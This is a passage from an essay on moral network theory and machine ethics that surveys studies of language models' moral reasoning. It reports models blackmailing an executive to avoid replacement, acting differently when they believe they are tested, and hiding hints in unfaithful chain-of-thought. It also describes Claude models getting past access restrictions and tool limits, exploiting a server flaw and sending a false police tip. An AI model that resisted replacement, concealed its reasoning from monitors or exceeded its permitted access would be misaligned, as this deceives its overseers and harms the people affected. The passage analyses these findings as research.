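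The irrelevant details may not entirely explain the reversal. The models may have seen the published stories during training, and a different group of people wrote the human answers to the new ones. Kilov and colleagues also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each story. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any measure. Either training in philosophy adds little to this skill, or the judges, who were members of the public, could not recognise what it adds. A test in which people choose the answer they find better may also favour persuasive answers over well-reasoned ones. *MoReBench* is less prone to this problem because its experts wrote their criteria in advance.

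Both tests used models that are now well behind the best available, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. The distinction between finding the relevant considerations and reasoning about them will probably stay useful for longer, because a model can reason carefully from a list that leaves out the most important consideration.

### How much to consider, and how far ahead

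More time to think does not by itself correct such an omission. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat moral reasoning as a problem of spending a limited amount of computation. Breadth, b, is the number of people or other things that a reasoner represents separately, plus the number of connections between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead to which the reasoner follows the consequences of an action. They propose a simple formula for the cost:

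cost = αb + βbH^p

The first term is the computation needed to represent the situation, and the second is the computation needed to work out what happens in it. The constants α and β weight the two terms, and p, which is at least 1, sets how fast the second term grows with depth. With α and β at 1, p at 2 and a budget of 100, a reasoner with a breadth of 10 can look three steps ahead, since 10 + 10 × 9 = 100. At a breadth of 20 it can look two steps ahead, and at 50 only one.

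Their worked example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. The platform can sanction the extremists alone or the connecting user as well. When it looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better, at −0.088 against −0.297, where 0 is perfect. By ten steps, resentment at the sanctions has spread, and sanctioning only the extremists scores better, at −0.581 against −0.715. A platform that lacks depth therefore makes the wrong choice because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see this effect. Lack of breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the platform lumps the extremists and the connecting user into a single group, it has to treat them all alike, so it cannot sanction only the extremists however far ahead it looks.

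Kanwal and colleagues describe ethical theories as ways of allocating the budget. Utilitarianism favors breadth because it counts everyone, while contractualism favors depth for a few people because it asks whether each person could reasonably object to an action. Virtue ethics uses almost none of the budget at the moment of choice because it relies on dispositions trained by earlier experience. This is close to Churchland's picture of moral skill, and it explains why such a skill is valuable when there is no time to think.

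This is doubtful as an account of the theories themselves. The framework assumes that every outcome has a correct score and treats prohibitions mainly as a way to shorten the search for a good one. A Kantian thinks that deceiving a patient would be wrong even for someone with unlimited time to calculate. Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that people with the same values may disagree because they use their limited computation differently. That could explain a disagreement between a hurried nurse and a hospital committee, but it is less likely to explain the dispute over abortion, which has lasted through decades of patient argument.

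Artificial agents do face this trade-off. Written steps allow a model to do more reasoning, but it still has to reason about the right things. In a *MoReBench* dilemma about using AI to support people's mental health, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients. Following the consequences for everyone else further into the future would not have corrected this omission.

An agent must also decide how to divide its limited resources before it has thought the case through. Kanwal and colleagues' formula leaves out the resources this decision uses, but a real agent can't always deliberate at length about how long to deliberate. The care robot has to see immediately that a missed heart tablet deserves more thought than a missed vitamin, which takes the kind of trained recognition that Churchland described.

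## Whether an artificial agent acts for moral reasons

Suppose the care robot learns that the missed tablet was for the user's heart, concludes that it should tell her daughter, and makes the call. A conscientious nurse might have done the same for a good reason, but the robot's behaviour doesn't show that it acted for that reason. Something other than the danger to the user might have produced its conclusion. Even if the danger did, the robot might not grasp it as a reason to call, as the nurse does. And the conclusion might not have influenced the call, if the robot's software phones the family every evening anyway.

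What caused an agent's verdict, what the agent understands and what controls its conduct are separate questions. Moral network theory addresses the first most fully.

### When a cause is not a reason

A general objection to explaining moral reasoning by a network's weights is that a situation can cause a verdict without anything in the causal chain being the agent's reason. For example, a robot trained on texts that often mention hearts in connection with emergencies might learn to phone relatives whenever it meets the word "heart". It would then reach the right verdict if its user missed a heart tablet, which is dangerous. But it would also phone if she kept her vitamins in a heart-shaped box, so the danger isn't its reason for phoning.

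The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The climber knows that letting go would do it, and this thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the other man to fall. A murderer would have had the same desire and belief, but the climber didn't let go in order to get rid of the weight. Davidson thought that reasons are causes, but his example shows that they have to cause the action in the right way, and nobody has managed to say exactly what that way is.

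Part of what is missing in the robot's case can be tested. Researchers could describe the same danger without the word "heart", or keep the word and remove the danger. If the verdict consistently depended on the danger rather than the word, the objection about the heart-shaped box would no longer apply. Passing this test requires a wider pattern of causes and effects, which a trained network could have. The philosophers discussed below disagree about whether an agent that passes also treats danger as a reason.

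### Principles that shape a verdict without being stated

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that quick intuitions produce most moral judgements and that people then confabulate, making up reasons they sincerely believe. In his best-known example, people read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and tell nobody. Most condemn what the siblings did and mention risks that the story has ruled out. Many keep their verdict even after giving up every reason for it.

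Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons reply in *Morphological Rationalism and the Psychology of Moral Judgment* (2007) that a principle can help to cause a judgement without anyone consciously thinking of it. They hold that the information in moral principles is part of the lasting structure of a person's cognitive system, and they call such information morphological. Horgan and Potrč explain in *The epistemic relevance of morphological content* that people use this information automatically, without first becoming conscious of it. Someone who condemns a lie at once, and only later cites a principle about lying, may therefore be right about why she condemned it.

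The surgery network shows how this is possible. It contains no statement that consent can excuse an injury, but it has a weight of −4 on consent. If an engineer changes that weight to 0, honest surgery scores 0.87 for wrongness instead of 0.13. The weight therefore gives consent the effect it should have under the principle.

However, a weight of −4 on the patient's foreign accent would be just as much a part of the network's structure. Horgan and Timmons show that unstated principles can shape a judgement, but one still has to find out which principles do so and whether they are good.

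The philosopher Christian Miller prefers Horgan and Timmons's account to Haidt's but sees a similar difficulty in people. He cites Bibb Latané and colleagues' review of 48 studies on how bystanders affect helping. In studies that used actors as bystanders, 75% of participants who were alone helped, compared with less than 53% of those in groups. In studies where the bystanders were also participants, the figures were 50% and 22%. Few people would give the presence of bystanders as their reason for not helping. If a fear of embarrassment is part of a person's lasting structure, it can cause her decision while she sincerely gives a different reason. Miller thinks that Horgan and Timmons's view could therefore support scepticism about whether people know their own motives.

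One advantage of studying networks is that engineers can change a weight or a pattern of activity and see how the verdict changes. But most users of a language model see only the explanations it writes about itself, so it matters whether those are accurate.

### Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway and colleagues gave language models more than 600 trolley problems and classified their stated reasons. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the reasons mostly concerned duties. When they explained an answer afterwards, far more of the reasons concerned consequences. A model could have been sensitive to both, but an explanation that changes depending on whether it comes before or after the answer is unlikely to be a complete account of what produced that answer.

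In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic directly tested what caused two models' answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written steps mentioned the hint. One kind of hint, which raised a moral question, told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave the answer stored there, and said to use the answer only if that was ethical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this hint in 41% of the cases where it relied on it, and DeepSeek R1 in 19%. Across all six kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%.

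The written steps usually contained an argument for the hinted answer based on the question's subject matter. A teacher who read only those steps would have thought the model had worked the answer out. Moral questions carry the same risk. A care robot might write a careful paragraph about privacy when it actually made its decision because of an instruction to avoid calling families.

Arcuschin and colleagues found the same kind of problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of factual questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered "yes" to both and supported each answer with a plausible argument. They measured this in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering, although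 the same Claude model often left out a planted hint it had used.

A model's explanation of its reasoning can also be false when it has no incentive to mislead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. It had learned this explanation separately from its own method of adding. Something similar could happen with moral explanations, which a model learns from people explaining their own judgements.

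These results don't mean that written steps never affect the answer. Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that steps may either produce the answer or merely justify one the model could have given without them. If a task is too hard to do without writing, as a long proof is, the writing has to contain much of the real reasoning. Most moral questions that researchers put to models don't require written steps. A model such as GPT-4o can answer the footbridge case without them, for example. Moral explanations are therefore among those that most need an independent check.

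All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Researchers could test them with the same design, by adding an irrelevant pressure to a moral case, such as a note that the care company prefers fewer calls, and checking whether it changes the verdict and whether the model mentions it.

### Whether a machine needs a moral code

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, and a computer can only follow rules, so it can't exercise moral judgement. They point out that even philosophers who defend general theories think applying them takes judgement. John Stuart Mill thought every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and W. D. Ross thought people have to study each situation to see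 which duty matters most.

In a similar example from Graff, whether a healthcare robot should alert a patient's family depends on, among other things, the patient's ability to decide for himself and whether his relatives are overbearing. A programmer who covered the second point with a rule about "appropriately concerned" families would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people can show through their tone of voice, the frequency of their visits and countless other signs.

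*What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* reaches a similar view from the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is the problem of how a thinker with a vast store of information can find what is relevant to the matter at hand. The paper argues that exceptionless general principles can't fully capture morality, and that people can master morality without principles that fully capture it.

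Defenders of moral network theory accept all of this, so they should reject the other premise. As Dancy pointed out, the rules a trained network follows are formulas for its activity and weights, not rules about moral matters. The lack of a moral code is therefore a reason to expect hand-written moral programs to fail, but not a reason to expect trained networks to fail.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a programmed machine can only pursue proxies for what matters morally. If an engineer tells it to avoid making people cry, it will not vaccinate children. The engineer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine will then fail in some other case the engineer did not foresee. A network trained on ratings has the same problem, because a high rating is also a proxy. Children learn from proxies too, such as a parent's smile, and many come to care about more than smiles. A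 good record isn't enough to show whether a given network has done the same or still pursues only the proxy. Graff notes that a system may have done the right thing so far by luck, and that it must also be one that would do the right thing in new situations.

### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a future machine might reach the same verdicts as a good person, and their second argument is meant to apply even to such a machine. On one common view, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, and on another it requires taking some consideration to count in favour of the action. They think machines can meet neither requirement, so even if a weapon spared every civilian, the fact that they were civilians would not be its reason for sparing them.

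Purves and his colleagues use examples of soldiers to argue that it matters whether an agent acts for moral reasons. One soldier is a sociopath who kills only people the laws of war permit him to kill, but not for any moral reason. Another obeys the same laws but enlisted because he hates the enemy's race. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, although neither breaks a rule. Purves and his colleagues think the unease comes from the soldiers' reasons, and that a machine without any moral reasons should trouble us in the same way.

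The unease may also come from our expectation that a racist soldier will behave badly as soon as the laws are unclear or nobody is watching. That expectation is hard to put aside, even for the sake of an example. A machine that protected civilians in every circumstance would give us no reason for it. Some unease may remain, since people want whoever kills to take the death seriously, but their own discussion of landmines suggests that it should not count for very much. An improved mine that could distinguish soldiers from children would choose its victims without acting for the right reasons, while an ordinary mine makes no choice at all, so their objection applies only to the improved mine. They accept this and reply that other considerations can outweigh the objection.

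Other philosophers hold that acting for reasons requires only responding to them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of this kind for people in 1998. On their view, someone is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it is her own and responds to reasons in the right way. It must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. In at least one possible situation, it must also lead her to act differently because she has a good reason to.

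A language model could plausibly meet the conditions about recognising and reacting to reasons. Its advice has an intelligible pattern if it recommends telling the daughter because the tablets are for the heart, withdraws that advice when it learns that they are vitamins, and does both across many descriptions of the case. Its answers to reworded trolley problems show that the pattern still has gaps. The ownership condition is harder to meet. Fischer and Ravizza think that people make a mechanism their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame, and a model's sentence "I take responsibility" is very weak evidence that it sees itself that way.

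### Whether moral agency requires feeling

Véliz thinks that responding to considerations in the right pattern is not enough to make something a moral agent. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and keep its promises, but it would never feel pain, guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of their behavior, and that neither can be a moral agent.

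Véliz asks us to imagine a robot that sees somebody struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The struggle gives the person's neighbour a reason to help, but Véliz says it is only "an instruction" for the robot, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Following David Hume, she holds that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. An agent also has to care, which requires being able to feel. She thinks people use their memories of pleasure and pain as a kind of laboratory when they imagine the effects of their actions.

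Véliz supports this by claiming that we can only program an algorithm and cannot persuade it with good reasons. That was a fair description of the systems she discusses, such as one that helps for-profit colleges find vulnerable people to advertise to. It does not fit a language model, which can change its advice during a conversation when someone gives it a relevant fact, even though its weights stay the same. But Véliz could give up this claim and keep her conclusion. She allows that a moral zombie would appear to respond to reasons. If someone asked it to stop stepping on their foot because it hurt, it would move, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to that reason.

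The example of the foot favours Véliz because the moral reason in it is a pain. Other moral reasons are less closely tied to feeling. For example, it is wrong to read a user's letters even if she never finds out and suffers nothing. Someone can understand this by knowing what the letters are for and who has a say over them, without recalling an injury of their own. Véliz can reply that only a creature with feelings could care about the letters. The dispute then depends on what caring is. If it is a lasting tendency to notice something, protect it and give up other things for its sake, rather than an experience, a machine could care.

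Her evidence from psychopaths doesn't distinguish between these. She argues that psychopaths are often intelligent but can't appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions. Purves and his colleagues agree, but acknowledge that the data also support the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts without being moved by them. Psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain. So if they are not moral agents, this capacity is not enough for moral agency, and their cases can't show that it is necessary.

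Véliz also makes a practical argument against a 2004 proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. They held that an artificial agent without a mind can be morally accountable if it is the source of something good or evil, though responsibility requires more. Véliz replies that describing machines this way has no benefit and helps the people who built and sold a harmful system escape blame. Her concern is reasonable, but it is a reason to assign blame carefully, not evidence about what machines are. A machine and its makers can also both be responsible, just as a hospital can be liable for a nurse's mistake even though the nurse is a moral agent.

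### Sparrow's argument that moral decisions are personal

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) starts with what it is to face a moral decision. He imagines a man named Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treating Zack, his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He types the details into an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well.

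Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly, although a man who let an app calculate his mortgage payments would not have. Anyone good at arithmetic can solve the mortgage problem, and it doesn't matter who does. But Adam's problem is his own, and if the decision was wrong, he can't pass the remorse on to the app. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same sentence may be profound from someone who has lived through a similar loss and banal "when printed on a tea towel".

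He concludes from this that machines can't be ethical. He argues that no decision is a machine's own in the way that this one is Adam's, because we can't make sense of a machine whose life is blighted by guilt. A machine also lacks a face and a body that could let us tell real remorse from pretence. He says no amount of output could remove the doubt about whether it reflected what was going on inside the machine.

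Adam's example is persuasive evidence that he should have thought for himself, but weaker evidence against the app. If he had asked it for considerations he had missed, and then thought hard about them, there would be little to object to. Sparrow himself says that anyone can usefully explain a moral theory or a new way of seeing a problem. A hospital committee may publish an unsigned report on a case like Zack's, and readers can tell that it is very well reasoned without knowing whether any member has lost a father. Moral reasoning can therefore be good even when it doesn't come from someone with moral authority.

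The argument about output also overlooks that researchers can examine and change a network's internal activity, as they did in the steering experiments, rather than rely on its words alone. Such tests could show that a model's apology had no effect on its later decisions. They could hardly show remorse, and Sparrow is probably right that nothing in today's machines corresponds to living with what one has done. If the robot's silence led to the user's death, the daughter could have its weights changed, but she could not sensibly forgive it. That is a good reason to deny that the robot is a full moral agent, but such a system could still reach its verdicts because of the considerations that justify them.

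### A patient whose judgement outlasted his conduct

Even a correct moral verdict with the right cause is of little use if it doesn't affect what the agent does. Churchland describes a patient, EVR, who had been a respected accountant and a good father and husband. When he was in his forties, surgeons removed a tumour from the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. His IQ after the operation was 140, the same as before. Within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility and made a series of ruinous financial decisions. His wife divorced him, and a second marriage soon failed.

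When Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested EVR in 1991 on hypothetical social problems and moral dilemmas, he did at least as well as healthy people, so he still had the kind of moral knowledge that a questionnaire can measure. Scans showed that the surgery had damaged his frontal cortex and its connections to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Churchland adopts the Damasios' explanation that somatic markers no longer reached the part of EVR's brain that was making plans. Somatic markers are the Damasios' name for the bodily reactions that normally warn people off a bad option when they consider it.

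This case is a problem for any version of moral network theory that treats morality as classification. Churchland's own version is broader, since he includes behavioural skills and gives them their own activation space. But EVR had these skills for decades, and could still work out what to do in an imaginary case. He lacked something that made his judgements influence his choices.

A small calculation shows how a network can have this defect. Suppose an agent scores each option by its usefulness for the task minus λ times its wrongness, where λ sets how much wrongness matters. Deceiving a patient has a usefulness of 1 and a wrongness of 0.87. Stopping to ask a doctor has a usefulness of 0.4 and a wrongness of 0.13. (The usefulness numbers are invented.) With λ at 1, deceiving scores 0.13 and asking scores 0.27, so the agent asks. With λ at 0.5, deceiving scores 0.57 and asking scores 0.34,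 so it deceives. Its verdicts on the two options are the same in both cases, so a test of its verdicts alone would find no difference.

EVR's case gives Véliz some support, because it suggests that emotion connects judgement to conduct in people. But λ plays a similar role in the example without any feeling, and the case can't show that the feeling itself is what matters. It is also a single case, EVR's failures were at least as much of prudence as of morality, and some psychologists dispute the Damasios' explanation of patients like him.

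### What models judge right and what they do

In an agent built on a language model, a further piece of software lies between the model's verdict and the action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model together with a harness, code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The model may write in one step that an action would be wrong and issue the tool call for it in the next.

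In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra tested whether models choose actions that match the values they state. They asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or opposed those values. The roughly 14,800 actions covered twelve cultures and eleven social topics. The models' choices often did not match their stated values, and the size of the mismatch varied widely between models and situations. But choosing an action from a list is still a kind of answer, so the study compares two kinds of judgement as much as it compares judgement with conduct.

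Lynch and colleagues tested conduct more directly in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study that gave models control of a fictional company's email. A model would learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat, so their correct moral verdict did not control what they did.

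The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement, so the rates don't indicate how often models would do this in ordinary use. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This makes good behaviour in an obvious test rather poor evidence about conduct elsewhere. (Training can narrow the gap between verdicts and actions, which is a question of design.)

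More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on the real internet. Claude got round restrictions in two ways. It reached data that a website had reserved for people with an access token or a paid account, and it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own page-fetching tool. In other cases it used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, or submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal in the cases it had found.

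Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of making up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. One page had a form for sending the police tips about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude used the form to tell them that it might have seen somebody "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

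The list of prohibitions failed as Graff and Véliz would expect, because the people who wrote it had not thought of this case. A person with the same list would have seen that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 would very probably have condemned it too, if somebody had asked. But the incident doesn't show whether the model judged the tip to be wrong and sent it anyway, like EVR, or never considered it as a moral matter. The second would be a failure of recognition, the skill that moral network theory puts first. Researchers could investigate by showing the model, in a separate conversation, a record of its steps up to the form and asking whether the next step was acceptable. If it condemned the step when asked but still took it when working, it had the moral knowledge but did not apply it to the task.

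Repeated runs offer another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, all with the same weights, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations. A single good run is therefore weak evidence of such an agent's character, and so is a single correct verdict. Researchers need to measure how often the agent's conduct follows its judgement when breaking a rule would help it finish the task.

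## What the theory implies for building moral machines

If moral competence is a trained skill, the care robot's developer should train the robot on cases, as a hospital trains a new nurse, rather than rely on a list of rules. Few builders of moral machines have taken this approach. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) cites a survey of more than fifty such systems, none of which focused mainly on virtue ethics, the moral theory closest to Churchland's.

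In 2008, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished three ways to build a moral machine. Top-down designers choose moral principles and program them in. Bottom-up designers let the machine learn or evolve its conduct, and hybrid designs combine the two approaches. Moral network theory favours learning, but a machine that learns from cases could be given only the verdicts or also the reasons for them. Recent experiments suggest that this choice matters a great deal.

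### Principles first

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) tests and compares designs in a small simulated world where a robot has to carry a parcel over a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about, and some fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into somebody on the bridge, it may push that person in. Dargasz also explains how a system by Emery Neufeld and colleagues would handle this scenario.

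Their system adds a "normative supervisor" to an agent that learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favouring actions that lead to a high total. The supervisor takes in statements about the situation, such as "there is a person on the bridge", and applies rules that its designers wrote beforehand, possibly ranked by priority. It uses deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, to work out which actions the rules allow, and the agent chooses among those. The agent therefore learns how to make deliveries but does not learn the moral rules it follows.

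Neufeld and colleagues tested an agent of this kind and found that a filter can block what the agent has learned to do. Dargasz reproduced the problem with her own filter in a world with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a person. A robot trained without the filter headed for the blocked bridge because that route was the shortest. With the filter on, it repeatedly tried to step onto that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 trials. When Dargasz kept the filter on during training, the robot learned to use the other bridge and delivered the parcel every time. A prohibition seems to work better if the agent learns the skill under it, and Churchland could accept that advice.

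The supervisor's main weakness is that it cannot operate until something supplies the statement about the person on the bridge. In the simulation, the program supplies that statement, but the care robot would have to recognise a danger before any rule about danger could apply.

### Learning first

Virtue ethics is about what kind of person to be, and it treats good acts as those a virtuous person would characteristically do. It suits trained networks because Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice, much as they learn a craft. Stenseke proposes to build each virtue as a trained disposition, a fairly stable tendency to respond to a kind of situation in a certain way. A robot lifeguard with this design would rescue a swimmer because it is courageous, without first comparing its options. The right virtues depend on the machine's job, so a companion for elderly people needs different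 ones from a self-driving car.

In Stenseke's framework, one network sorts situations by the virtue they call for. Each virtue is another network that selects an action or, in the simplest case, a single unit that chooses between two actions. A separate network classifies the outcome, and a reward function scores it against an aim the developers chose. He calls this aim eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. If the score rises, training strengthens the tendency that produced the action.

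Because the agent learns from outcomes, this approach could look like an indirect form of utilitarianism. Stenseke replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. That is a fair description of how the agent acts, but the choice of how to score outcomes still determines which traits count as virtues.

In 2017, Don Howard and Ioan Muntean proposed developing a network's virtues with an evolutionary method, in which a program creates many networks with random settings and scores each one. It then discards the worst, makes new networks by combining and randomly altering the best, and repeats the process. Howard and Muntean would evolve both the weights and the arrangement of the units. They hoped to produce a network that had "a minimal and optimal set of virtues" and could solve enough moral problems.

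According to Stenseke, they reported only partial results, from networks that learned to spot irregularities in moral data, and did not make clear how their agents would act in a moral situation. He also objects that there are far too many possible networks to search. Stenseke was promoting a rival design, but his objection is plausible, since the successes he mentions with similar methods came in limited, well-defined tasks such as games. Another difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is that evolution improves whatever the score measures, so somebody still has to say which moral problems a network has solved.

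Stenseke built and tested a simple version of his own design, described in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi‑agent tragedy of the commons* (2022). In his simulation, BridgeWorld, a hundred agents live on a central island and cross bridges to look for food on four other islands. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water. Agents choose whether to rescue each other, whether to share food, and whether to lie about where food is. Three numbers between −1 and 1 represent each agent's courage, generosity and honesty.

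When an agent falls into the stream, the program draws a random stream level L between −1 and 1. Another agent on the same bridge attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than L. The attempt succeeds with probability (1 − L)/2, and if it fails, both agents drown. An attempt therefore results in an average of 2 × (1 + L)/2 = 1 + L deaths, compared with one death if nobody tries. Attempts save lives on average only when L is below 0, so if there is only one possible rescuer, the best level of courage for the group is 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness, as Aristotle's view of virtue as a mean would suggest.

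Stenseke compared three aims, which rewarded agents for serving themselves, for earning praise and avoiding blame from others, or for a mixture of selfish and selfless ends. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same aim. The table compares the death rates of these agents with those of agents that did not learn. Even without learning, the latter were subject to natural selection, because the program replaced dead agents with the offspring of others.

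| Aim | Deaths without copying | Deaths with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 24% more | 66% more |
| Praise and blame | 10% fewer | 7% fewer |
| Mixed selfish and selfless | 25% fewer | 26% fewer |

Praise made the agents reckless and too ready to give food away. Their small advantage could easily be due to chance, since death rates among the agents that did not learn varied widely between runs. Copying successful agents made the selfish population much worse, because the most successful agents by its standard were the most selfish. Learning from role models therefore still requires a good standard for choosing them.

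The experiment shows that reward can tune a disposition, but it is a weak test of moral network theory. The program sent every request for help straight to the matching virtue, so no agent had to recognise that a situation called for courage or handle a conflict between honesty and kindness. Stenseke acknowledges that he left out such conflicts. Each virtue was also a single threshold, in effect a rule with one adjustable number. The agents did not need the learned prototypes central to Churchland's account.

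### Rewards limited by reasons

A hybrid design can let the machine learn its principles from cases. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose an agent that learns from rewards but may choose only actions that fit its moral reasons. They represent these reasons in the philosopher John Horty's logic, which consists of default rules and an order of priority among them. Each rule links a fact to an obligation and holds unless a conflicting rule of higher priority defeats it.

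For the delivery robot, one rule says that if somebody is on the bridge, the robot should wait. The other says that if somebody is drowning, it should carry out a rescue. The dilemma arises when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. The robot then works out what it may do in four steps:

1. It collects the rules whose conditions hold, which here are both of them.
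2. It checks whether any next move would satisfy both. A rescue requires a step onto the bridge and waiting rules that step out, so no move does.
3. It looks for the set of rules that survives the conflict. If rescuing has priority, only the rescue rule survives. If the robot has not yet learned a priority, either rule could survive on its own, and it picks one at random.
4. It removes every move that does not fit the surviving rule, and the part trained by reward chooses from the rest.

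Suppose the robot picks the waiting rule and the person drowns. A "moral judge", who may be a human observer, says that the robot should have attempted a rescue because somebody was drowning. If the robot doesn't already have the rule of attempting a rescue when somebody is drowning, it adds it. It then ranks this rule above the ones it just followed, so that it will put rescuing first from then on.

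These rules resemble Guarini's contributory standards, but the robot ranks its reasons and does not weigh them, so five people on the bridge count no more than one. Correction can also make the ranking contradictory. Suppose the judge has taught the robot to rank rescuing above waiting, but one day the river is shallow and the judge says that the robot should have waited. The robot will then rank each above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback for later work, but this judge was right both times. To distinguish the two cases, the robot needs the concept of a shallow river, which somebody has to supply in this design.

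Dargasz built the first working version. One of the robot's networks learned to deliver parcels, another to rescue people, and a third to estimate the risk of pushing someone off a bridge. After feedback from an automated judge that put rescue ahead of delivery, the robot made its delivery in all 1,000 test runs and rescued someone in all 631 runs in which somebody fell in. It pushed people off the bridge in 44 runs, exactly the ones in which it had detected a conflict between its two obligations.

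An agent with no explicit reasons did better than the reason-based robot. Dargasz trained it on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing, with enough weight on the moral part to make good conduct the most rewarding policy. It delivered every parcel, completed 874 rescues in 874 runs and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still reach somebody in the water in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and it went there to wait in advance, whereas the reason-based robot had no reason to act until somebody was in the water.

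Dargasz argues that the comparison favours an agent that has learned the details of one world, whereas a priority among reasons also applies in others. The robot did apply its priority in other worlds, but the results were not always good. In a version where a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the other person into the water and a swimmer had a 30% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed people into the water 450 times in 1,000 dilemmas and completed only 413 rescues. Dargasz maintains that the robot's reasoning was sound, because the judge did not know these probabilities. But a human judge who saw the results would surely want to reconsider, and a robot that follows a strict ranking cannot take the odds into account.

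Another test supports Churchland's view of skill, since the robot could infer an obligation without having the skill to fulfil it. Dargasz moved the place where people fell in. The robot still inferred correctly that it ought to rescue them, but it went to the old spot and completed only 99 rescues in the 396 runs where somebody fell. Retraining only the rescue network corrected the problem.

### Cases and reasons in the training of Claude

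These simulations are given the morally relevant facts, but language models have to find them in text, so language models provide a better test of the advice to train on cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in tests like the one in which models blackmailed an executive, where models had often made a correct moral judgement and then acted against it. Their three tests gave the model chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

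The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on similar cases. They generated thousands of scenarios that tempted the model to act unethically, kept about 10,000 answers in which it resisted, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried answers that also discussed the ethics of the situation. To get these, they gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote the answers, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instruction before training.

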